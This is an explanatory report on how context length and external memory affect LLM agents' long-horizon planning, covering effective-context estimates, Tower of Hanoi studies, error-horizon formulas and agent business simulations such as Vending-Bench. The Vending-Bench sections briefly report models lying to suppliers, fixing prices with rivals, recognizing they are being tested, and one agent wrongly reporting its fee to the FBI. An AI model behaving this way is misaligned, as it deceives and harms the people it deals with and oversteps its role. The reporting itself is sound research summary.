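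Suppose a model has to count how many of 5,000 customer complaints are about late deliveries. Searching for the word "late" would miss many of them. The model could instead write a program that divides the complaints into 100 batches of 50, has a separate copy of itself count the relevant ones in each batch, and adds up the results, so that no copy has more than 50 complaints in its context window.

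On an Oolong test with about 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44 percent when it read the text directly and 56.5 percent with this method. On a harder version that required comparing pairs of entries, the score rose from almost zero to 58 percent. The inputs in both tests fit in GPT-5's window, so the improvement came from organizing the work better. The method also handled collections of several million tokens, which were too large for the window. On short inputs, reading the text directly worked slightly better.

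Dividing the work between agents has a similar effect. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information on the web. A single agent scored 88.0 percent with up to ten million tokens in total and compaction each time its context reached 200,000. A lead agent with helpers, each limited to a million tokens, scored 93.3 percent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the teams used more tokens overall.

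These methods make performance depend less on window size, but they rely on the model being able to divide the problem. Counting complaints is easy to divide, but noticing that a supplier's remark in March contradicts an invoice from October is harder, because a copy of the model that receives only one of them has no reason to report it.

### Calculating effective context

Developers rarely publish a model's effective context for a given task and score, but two scores at different lengths are enough to estimate it. The table uses the GraphWalks breadth-first search scores that Anthropic published in June 2026. These are F1 scores, which fall when a model leaves out correct nodes or includes wrong ones. The last column is the estimated length at which the model would score 80.

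| Model | Score at 256,000 tokens | Score at 1 million | Effective context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 954,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 512,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 405,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 188,000 |

Like Epoch AI's method, the calculation assumes that each doubling of the input costs the same number of points. If s is the score at the shorter length L and d is the loss per doubling, then

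$$L_{80} = L \times 2^{(s-80)/d}$$

Going from 256,000 tokens to a million doubles the length twice. Mythos 5 lost 11.7 points over that range, or 5.85 per doubling. It started 11.1 points above 80, so at that rate its score would fall to 80 after 11.1 / 5.85, or about 1.9, doublings. That multiplies the length by 3.7, from 256,000 to about 954,000 tokens.

All four models can take in about a million tokens, but their effective contexts differ by a factor of five. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the others is somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.5's effective context is extrapolated, because it is below the shortest length in the table. Its scores also come from OpenAI, while Anthropic graded its own models with a corrected scoring method that gives credit for an empty answer when no node qualifies.

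Effective context also depends heavily on the required score. If Mythos 5 has to score 90 instead of 80, its effective context drops from 954,000 tokens to 292,000. A planner that can't tolerate many mistakes therefore has much less usable memory than one that can check its work and try again.

The task matters just as much. On the parents task, Opus 4.8 scored 99.3 at 256,000 tokens and 83.3 at a million, which puts its effective context at about 1.4 million tokens instead of 405,000. Mythos 5 fell only from 99.96 to 97.5, so the data show only that its effective context on this task is more than a million tokens. The formula gives 20 billion, but that number is meaningless because it extends a line through two nearby points across 16 doublings.

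A larger window could therefore help Mythos 5 find parents in a bigger graph. But all four models fall below 80 on breadth-first search before their windows are full, so a larger window would not raise their effective context on that task.

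## Working out how much memory a plan needs

A plan can be long and still need little memory. A cook following a recipe with a thousand steps has to know the current step and the state of the food, and can forget nearly everything that came before. So whether a larger context window would make a model a better planner depends on how much information the plan requires at any one time.

### Memory and time

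Computer scientists study how much memory a computation needs with the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, and a head that moves along the tape. At each step, the head reads one cell, rewrites it and moves one cell left or right according to fixed rules. Memory is measured by the number of cells the computation uses, and time by the number of steps. Because the machine can overwrite its cells, it can run a very long computation on a short tape. Twenty cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 can have about a million different contents, and every extra cell doubles that number.

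More memory makes more problems solvable. Theorists proved in 1965 that for any reasonable amount of memory, a machine needs more to solve some problems, however long it runs. But many computations need much less memory than their length suggests. In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that a machine can redo any computation of t steps using only about √(t log t) memory. For a million steps, that is about 4,500 cells, ignoring a constant factor, although the low-memory version may take far longer.

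Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, connected this theory to language models by proving that transformers with a context window of length s can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. One direction is easy to prove, because a Turing machine can keep the last s tokens on its tape and calculate the next one. For the other, they designed a transformer that uses its window as a queue. At each step it reads the oldest token, which is about to drop out of the window, and writes an updated version at the end.

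Earlier proofs had suggested that the window must grow with the number of steps. Solutions to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, can take an enormous number of moves, but this result implies that the window only has to hold the current layout and some working space.

The theorem assumes that the model can write any number of tokens, that the window is at least as long as the input, and that attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring position, whereas real models spread it out. It shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.

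The construction is also slow. It writes about s tokens for each step of the Turing machine, so a million steps on a 1,000-cell tape would take about a billion tokens. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), cut this to about s^c tokens per step, where adding layers or attention heads can make c as small as desired. With c = 0.1, the same tape would need about two tokens per step, again ignoring constants.

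*Position* (2026) objects to proofs that let the context window grow with the input. Such proofs describe a family of models, one for each length, while a real system has one fixed window and relies on other software to manage what goes into it. This is a fair objection to calling a single model a universal computer, but it matters less for estimating how much memory a task needs. It also means that a real planner's performance depends on what is in the window.

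### A million moves, twenty positions

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move 20 disks, one has to move the top 19 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the 19 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

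The state of the puzzle is tiny by comparison. It is just which peg each disk is on, because the size rule fixes the order within each stack. Twenty disks have about 3.5 billion possible arrangements, and 32 bits, the size of four characters of plain text, are enough to identify any one of them. When the number of disks is even, a simple rule gives the next move. On every other move, the smallest disk goes one peg to the right, or from the last peg back to the first. In between, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The solver therefore needs to remember only the rule, the positions and the previous move.

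*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, used this puzzle and three others to argue that reasoning models have a basic limit. The models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew, and on the Tower of Hanoi the models began to fail at about eight disks. Including the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more.

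Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came from limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not 13, and in one replication a model's answer broke off with a note about keeping it from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, has no solution for six or more pairs of people in a three-seat boat. Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures.

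Lawsen was right about River Crossing, but output limits don't explain the early failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4 percent of the allowance. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. With ten disks, Claude often made its first error around move 100. The correct programs are weak evidence of reasoning, because the standard solution is in many textbooks.

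Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the latest position. The model still had difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Two copies working together with a shared memory did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. The number of moves a puzzle takes is a poor guide to its difficulty. Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work.

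### How small errors shorten a plan

Occasional slips can also make a model fail at a long task, even if it has enough memory and knows the method. The planning horizon is the number of steps a system can carry out before its chance of full success falls below a stated level. If each step has a probability p of being right, the chance of getting H steps right in a row is p^H. Setting this equal to the required chance of success, s, gives the formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

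$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With s = 0.5, an accuracy of 0.99 per step gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 0.999 gives about 693. At accuracies this high, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can make the horizon ten times as long. For an even chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, a model could make at most one error per 1.5 million moves.

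The formula also shows how a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. A model that gets 99.7 percent of moves right at every puzzle size would solve the seven-disk puzzle about 68 percent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 46 percent, the nine-disk puzzle 22 percent and the ten-disk puzzle 5 percent.

However, the formula assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects one. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fit the data poorly. They propose instead that small inaccuracies in attention build up until they tip the model into a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When q = 2, the accuracy a on a task of length c simplifies to

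$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

Suppose a model gets a task of length 100 right half the time. If its errors are independent, it should be right 71 percent of the time at length 50 and 25 percent at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli's formula gives 94 and 16 percent. So a model that is nearly perfect on short tasks may fail on long ones sooner than the horizon formula suggests. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks and three models, using about 200,000 prompts. It mostly fitted well but failed completely in one case.

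### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found another reason why errors are not independent. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models didn't have to plan or know any facts. Most got the first turn right almost every time, but even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

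To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so context length was not their main problem. But past errors still made even these large models less accurate.

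Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced it for models that did not reason, so less memory gave better results in this task. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, although it too had enough memory for more. These are 2025 models, and their successors can probably handle more steps.

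### A million steps in small pieces

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. They called the model separately for each move. Each call contained the solution strategy, the current positions and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new positions. Ordinary software passed these on to the next call, so no call contained the full history of moves.

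They also had the model vote on each step. The software kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and threw out any that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one gets k votes ahead first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 99.9 percent. With p = 0.99, the chance is only about 34 percent, but requiring a lead of four votes raises it to 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains practical for very long tasks.

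All 1,048,575 moves were correct. Voting on each step matters because it catches an error before later steps build on it. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote on final answers instead, they got only a small improvement. The method also needs errors that differ between attempts. In two runs on the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini never made an error on the same step in both runs, although one step of the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting.

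This is strong evidence that a long plan does not need a long context. But Meyerson and colleagues divided the task in advance and supplied a strategy that gives the one right move at every step, which a business plan doesn't have. They tested how well a model carries out a plan, not whether it can make one.

In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) went a little further and trained small models to manage the division themselves. Their "structured context window" is an external memory made of blocks. At each step the model reads one block, writes new instructions into others and specifies which block to read next. For the Tower of Hanoi, a simple stack is enough. The model replaces the instruction "move 20 disks" with "move 19 disks, move the largest, move 19 disks", and always works on the top instruction. The stack never holds more than about 40 instructions, however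 many moves have been made.

They also proved a theorem about why this should help. If irrelevant text piles up in the context, the chance of an error at each step rises until the model is guessing at random. With only relevant text, it stays constant. If the error rate starts at 0.1 percent, the model recovers from an error at most 1 percent of the time, and there are 100 possible tokens, then in the long run the model has at least a 9 percent chance of being in a wrong state with a clean context and at least a 99 percent chance with a cluttered one. This result is too pessimistic for the best current models, which can find the right passage among similar ones in nearly a million tokens.

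The small trained models solved every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to 20 disks and 449 of 450 maze searches. Qwen3.5-9B, which is about 778 times larger, solved none of the mazes, even with the same external memory. Well-organized memory was therefore not enough without training in how to use it. The small models had also learned from examples of the correct procedure, and their Tower of Hanoi training included puzzles of every size in the test.

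### Planning without writing anything down

The methods so far keep intermediate steps in text. In latent planning, a model works out several steps in its activations before it writes anything, which is closer to what people do in their heads. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured latent planning in *The Depth Ceiling* with star-shaped maps, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a center. The model receives a list of links and the endpoint of one path, and must immediately name the first stop on that path. All the paths look alike from the center, so the model has to trace the links to do better than chance.

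A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps ahead. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few solved examples, with its written reasoning turned off. Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer, so a 1% increase in size corresponds to only about a 0.05% increase in planning depth. The larger models were better at handling maps with more paths. These depths are generous, because a model was credited with a depth if it beat chance with just one of the numbers of paths tested.

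The limit seems to come partly from how models learn. No model trained only on six-step maps learned to solve them, but some trained on shorter maps could then handle up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps by training on easy and hard maps together. When they let models write out the steps, the models learned 20-step maps in only 20 training updates.

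*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied a much simpler kind of planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80 percent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found activity inside the larger models that represented the coming word. Suppressing it made "an" less likely, so the models were using it to choose the article.

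With rhyming couplets, the models often had a rhyme ready early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. In both studies, latent planning improved with model size but remained shallow. A model that had to plan its strategy entirely in its activations would be badly limited. Writing the plan down would give it far more room, but would leave text that others might read.

### Which plans run short of memory

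Search is the clearest example of how memory and time can replace each other. Suppose a planner has ten options at every move. If it explores all positions one move ahead, then all positions two moves ahead, and so on, it has to store about ten billion positions to look ten moves ahead. Ten times the memory lets it look 11 moves ahead, so the elasticity of search depth with respect to memory is about 0.04. If it instead follows one line of play to the end before going back to try another, it needs to store only the current line and the options it has not tried. This saves memory but takes more time, because the planner may examine the same position many times.

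Extra memory does not help a planner that searches badly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning problems. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at judging whether a move is allowed and what it would change. But they were barely better at judging whether a goal can be reached at all, or which conditions every successful plan must meet along the way, such as having the key before opening a locked door.

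Huang and colleagues also gave the models files to record unexplored options, visited states and dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use the files properly were no more accurate than with a chain of thought alone. These models were much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may use the files better.

| Task | What the planner must keep | Most likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with a known method | Disk positions and the last move | Accuracy per step |
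| Searching one line at a time | The current line and untried options | Time |
| Searching all lines at once | Every position reached so far | Memory |
| Judging whether a goal is reachable | Often only a short description | Search |
| Planning without writing | Intermediate steps in activations | Depth of latent planning |
| Checking a new promise against all earlier ones | Every promise that still matters | Memory |

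A larger memory should help most when many facts affect each other and the planner can't tell in advance which ones it will need. This may be the case for an agent running a simulated business, or for a player whose opponent remembers every earlier round.

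## Comparing planning with more and less memory

To find out whether more memory makes an agent a better planner, researchers have to run the same model on the same task, with the same tools and budget, and change only the amount of memory. A new model usually has a longer context window than an old one, but it also tends to be larger and better trained, so if it plans better, memory may not be the reason.

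Comparisons of planning with more and less memory can be misleading. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and a vending machine, and has a simulated year to make money. Grok 4.3 finished with $35 on average and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. But *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, reports that the instructions to every agent include a context limit of 69,000 tokens. If both models had that limit, none of the increase came from a longer context window.

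Results can also differ widely when memory is equal. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, each with a 128,000-token context and room for 20 notes. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into an average of 1.43 million, while four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

Even a comparison within one model can mislead, because memory software usually adds new tools and instructions as well as stored information. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) separated these effects by also running four models in the software without any learned content. The software alone made no measurable difference to any of them. Adding the learned content raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by about 10 points and had no measurable effect on the other three.

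### The original Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports one of the few tests that changed only how much recent history a model could see. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, sets prices and instructs a second agent that fills the vending machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens, and ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

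At each step the model normally receives the last 30,000 tokens of this history. It can also write to a scratchpad, a table of named entries and a searchable database, none of which has a stated size limit. The score is the agent's net worth at the end.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218. One person who did the task for five hours reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

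Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history. The agents with more history did worse. All three groups used the note-taking tools about equally, so the agents with the least history did not make up for it by taking more notes.

This result is surprising, but it comes from one small model and five runs per setting. At 30,000 tokens, only two of the five runs ended with a higher net worth than they started with. One lucky or unlucky run could have changed the ranking.

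The failures usually began when the agent misunderstood a delivery. It received an email with an expected arrival date and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. When the second agent could not find them, the first one turned to unrelated actions instead of waiting a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The agent had misread its situation, and it is not obvious that more room for old messages would have helped.

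Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down when their memory filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day the memory became full with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns.

The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. With nine models, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. It also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 although its memory did not fill until day 111. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even this would not show that a full memory causes sales to stop, because a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day will tend to both fill its memory and stop selling later.

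Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days after that. This counts against the idea that growing input caused the breakdowns, since the input had stopped growing by then. The timing fits better with agents getting into trouble once they start to lose old information. But if that were the cause, a memory of 60,000 tokens should have worked better than one of 10,000, and it didn't.

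### Repeating the comparison on newer models

The closest repeat on a recent model, *EdgeBench* (2026), instead favored a longer context window. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. Both versions could also keep files and notes outside the window. The million-token version scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

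The longer window helped even with external memory available, but a window five times as long added only a few points. The lead also shrank slightly as the work went on. If agents needed the longer window mainly to keep track of a long history, we would expect the lead to grow.

An agent seems to need little of its full history if it has a decent summary. *You don't need long context* (2026) compared agents that kept their full history with agents that replaced it with a summary whenever it reached a set limit. Across six benchmarks and various limits, summarizing changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by between −3.7 and +5.6 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. For each model, summarizing lowered the score by more than two points in at most 5 of the 22 settings.

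Cutting the history without a good replacement is more harmful. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks with 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36 percent when agents had their normal history and by about 50 percent when they had a bounded context. Padding the context with extra text lowered success overall but didn't make it fall noticeably faster as tasks got longer. The number of steps therefore mattered more than the amount of text, as we would expect from the horizon formula.

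*T1* (2026) describes a training run in which the requested summary length did not fit the context budget, and 98.3 percent of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agents were left with a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30.

An agent can need a large context window and still perform better when it keeps less in it. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trained a search agent with nine billion parameters. Cutting its context from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of searches that ended in a valid answer from 99.9 to 67 percent. But at 128,000 tokens, the agent was more accurate when it discarded old search results than when it kept them all.

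### Vending machines in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder than the original. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. It also has better tools for notes and reminders. In the September update, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515 after a year, while Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422. A new version of a model did not always earn more than the one before:

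| Model | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | $9,619 (5.6) | $14,428 (6) |
| Grok | $9,047 (4.6) | $10,537 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus | $11,182 (5) | $9,235 (5.5) |

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating or changing suppliers. Some models also lie to suppliers or fix prices with rivals. Models still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

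Knowing more about the task does not guarantee a good plan either. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 realized it was in a test and even recalled how the original paper had modeled demand. It suspected that suppliers were fake and complaints were test questions. But it placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and came twelfth.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger simulation, in which five current models were given 20 machines to run for 180 days and a notebook that survives when the software compacts the context. Four of the five, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, finished behind a simple inventory-control program with fixed rules. The agents had trouble turning feedback into better policies, and keeping a record of the feedback does not do that for them.

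### Giving game players a memory

Strategy games are useful for testing external memory because a player can learn from earlier games. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2025) presents EpicStar, an agent that plays the war game StarCraft II. EpicStar stores past experiences in episodic memory and uses working memory to select what to observe and which variables to consider. Against the game's built-in opponent at difficulty level 6, it won 15 percent of its games, while an earlier agent with the same language model won 8.3 percent. EpicStar also used 14.5 percent as many tokens as the earlier agent.

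The two agents have different designs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Wu and Hu removed other parts of EpicStar one at a time, but they didn't include a test without episodic memory, which is the most relevant test here.

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, ran a cleaner test with the card game Slay the Spire 2. A game takes hundreds of decisions, and people win about 16 percent of games at the lowest difficulty. For each strategic decision, the agent gets a fresh prompt of about 5,000 tokens instead of a growing transcript. The software builds this prompt from the current state, the rules and, depending on the condition, two kinds of memory. Episodes are summaries of earlier games, and skills are short strategy guides that appear in certain types of situations.

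| Condition | Wins in 10 games |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no stored memory | 3 |
| Full prompt, no stored memory | 4 |
| Full prompt and hand-written skills | 6 |
| Full prompt and skills filled in from templates | 6 |
| Full prompt, hand-written skills and episodes | 6 |

Wins increased from three to six, but a difference at least this big would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Part of the increase may also come from the better prompt. With the prompt held constant, skills added two wins and episodes added none.

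Skills were the most successful kind of memory, but also the least like remembering. People wrote the original skills, so adding them resembles giving a player a strategy guide. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same skills and episodes to other models, Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game.

Two publicly available agents that keep a growing transcript were also tested, and each lost all five of its games. In one run the prompt reached about 500,000 tokens. These losses are weak evidence about the effect of keeping a transcript, because the agents differed in many other ways and one of them often tried to make invalid moves.

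*PRO-LONG* (2026) reported a larger gain from giving a coding agent a complete log of its own play, which it could search with short programs. Over five runs on a set of games, the agent averaged 41.2 percent with the log and 24.0 percent without it. The benefit was greatest in games that required longer reasoning. Removing the tools for writing and editing files from the agent with the log lowered its score by only 2.9 points, so it hardly needed notes of its own. Agents without the log used 59 percent of their actions to manage files, compared with 19 percent for agents with it.

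### What agents write down

Agents often write notes that don't help them. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never reread them. Claude 3.5 Haiku also used the scratchpad heavily and sold almost nothing. However, in *YC-Bench* (2026), a simulation of running a start-up, scratchpad use was the best single predictor of success across 12 models. Better models may take more notes, so this doesn't show that the notes caused the success.

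The last price paid was an obvious thing for the AI shopkeepers in E-Commerce Bench to write down. Across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, Fan and colleagues found no clear sign that 16 of the 18 models got lower prices as the year went on.

Many memory systems have a model turn its experience into general lessons and keep revising them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this often helps at first and then does harm. They gave a coding agent a stream of colored-grid puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-1 and let it inspect, revise and delete its own memory. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the agent solved with four different models.

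| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The best scores somewhat overstate the benefit of memory, because the highest of several measurements is partly luck. The last column is the fairer comparison. By then, memory had made two models worse, left one at its starting score and helped only Claude Sonnet 5.

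In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in a set without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it drew its lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so repeatedly rewriting the lessons must have caused the decline.

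The paper found three reasons for this: models combine lessons from problems that only look alike, drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, and generalize from a few near-identical cases. As an example of the second, an agent running a vending machine might learn that one supplier is the cheapest for orders of more than 100 cans. If it records only that this supplier is the cheapest, it may overpay on smaller orders.

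Storing more material can make results worse. In a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.20 with no memory, 0.64 with lessons drawn from 8 examples, and 0.20 again with lessons from 128. Scores held up much better when the agent used unedited records of the same examples instead of lessons.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with memory. A language model judge traced 52 percent of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20 percent of cases, the item was wrong. In others, it was valid but did not apply, or the agent misused it.

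Keeping only records of successful attempts does not solve the problem, since a success doesn't show which of its steps were necessary. In *AdMem* (2026), an agent given instructions derived from successful attempts did worse than one with no memory in seven of eight domains, though each setting was run only once.

### Keeping the history or extracting the facts

Summaries and lessons leave things out, so an alternative is to give the model the full history. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared this with a store of extracted facts. In one condition, GPT-5-mini received the full history of conversations with a user. In the other, a smaller model had extracted short facts from the history, and GPT-5-mini received the 20 that best matched the question.

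| Test | Average history (tokens) | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, fact store |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 15,966 | 92.9% | 57.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 | 69.8% | 62.5% |
| LongMemEval | 101,601 | 82.4% | 49.0% |

The full history gave the best results on all three tests. Its lead was smallest on PersonaMem, whose questions cover stable traits and preferences that are easy to state as short facts.

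On LongMemEval, GPT-5-mini had about 97 times as much text to read with the full history as with retrieved facts. Its odds of a correct answer rose from about 0.96 to 4.7, a substantial gain but far from proportional (an elasticity of 0.35). The gain also depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 48.2 percent with the full history, slightly below GPT-5-mini with retrieved facts.

The fact store is cheaper for anyone who asks many questions. Extracting the facts cost about 4.4 cents per conversation, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. Sending the full history cost 2.9 cents per question. At those prices, the store would be cheaper from the second question. But providers charge 90 percent less for text they have recently processed. With that discount, the store breaks even at about ten questions and saves about 26 percent after 20.

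These tests measure recall, and a different memory setup may work better for planning. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. An agent that actively managed its memory completed more than 80 percent of the tasks, compared with about 45 percent for one that relied on a long context alone.

An agent can also keep the full record outside its window and search it when necessary, as in PRO-LONG. *Context as an Environment* (2026) tested what happens when such a system keeps only summaries and discards the originals. This hurt performance more than any other change it tested, and scores fell to nearly zero on questions that needed an exact value from the past. A negotiator might need such a value, for example the price the other side offered in March.

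### Finding the right entry and dropping the old ones

A memory store is useful only if the agent can still find the right entry as the store grows. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the relevant conversations in the store and adding up to 400 irrelevant ones. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and the agent had searched its memory at most twice.

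With a memory system called HippoRAG, success fell by 16 to 20 percentage points as irrelevant conversations were added to the store, although all the evidence was still there. With another system, LiCoMemory, success barely changed, going from 78.6 to 78.5 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 81.4 to 80.1 percent for the much larger Qwen3-235B. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, success was only about 53 percent even before any irrelevant conversations were added.

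Some failures came from searching too many times rather than answering incorrectly. With a third system, Mem0, the two larger models exceeded the limit of two searches in about 80 percent of cases with the largest memory store. They might have found the answer eventually, but in a live negotiation the delay could be as harmful as forgetting.

Retrieving too much can make an agent perform worse. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), showing an agent all its notes at every step helped, but the agent scored 2.8 points higher when a second agent chose which notes to show it. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) found that giving an agent complete records of similar past successes was worse than giving it nothing, probably because most of each record concerned a different stage of the task from the one the agent was on. A plan divided into stages raised the agent's success rate on simulated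 household tasks to 92 percent.

Outdated entries are harder to ignore than irrelevant ones. When setting the price of a drink, a system can easily disregard a note about the weather, but it could mistake last month's price for the current one. Shao and colleagues did not test outdated or contradictory entries, so the stability they found with LiCoMemory may not extend to a business whose prices keep changing. Wang and Sun's results with lists of changing values suggest that it might not.

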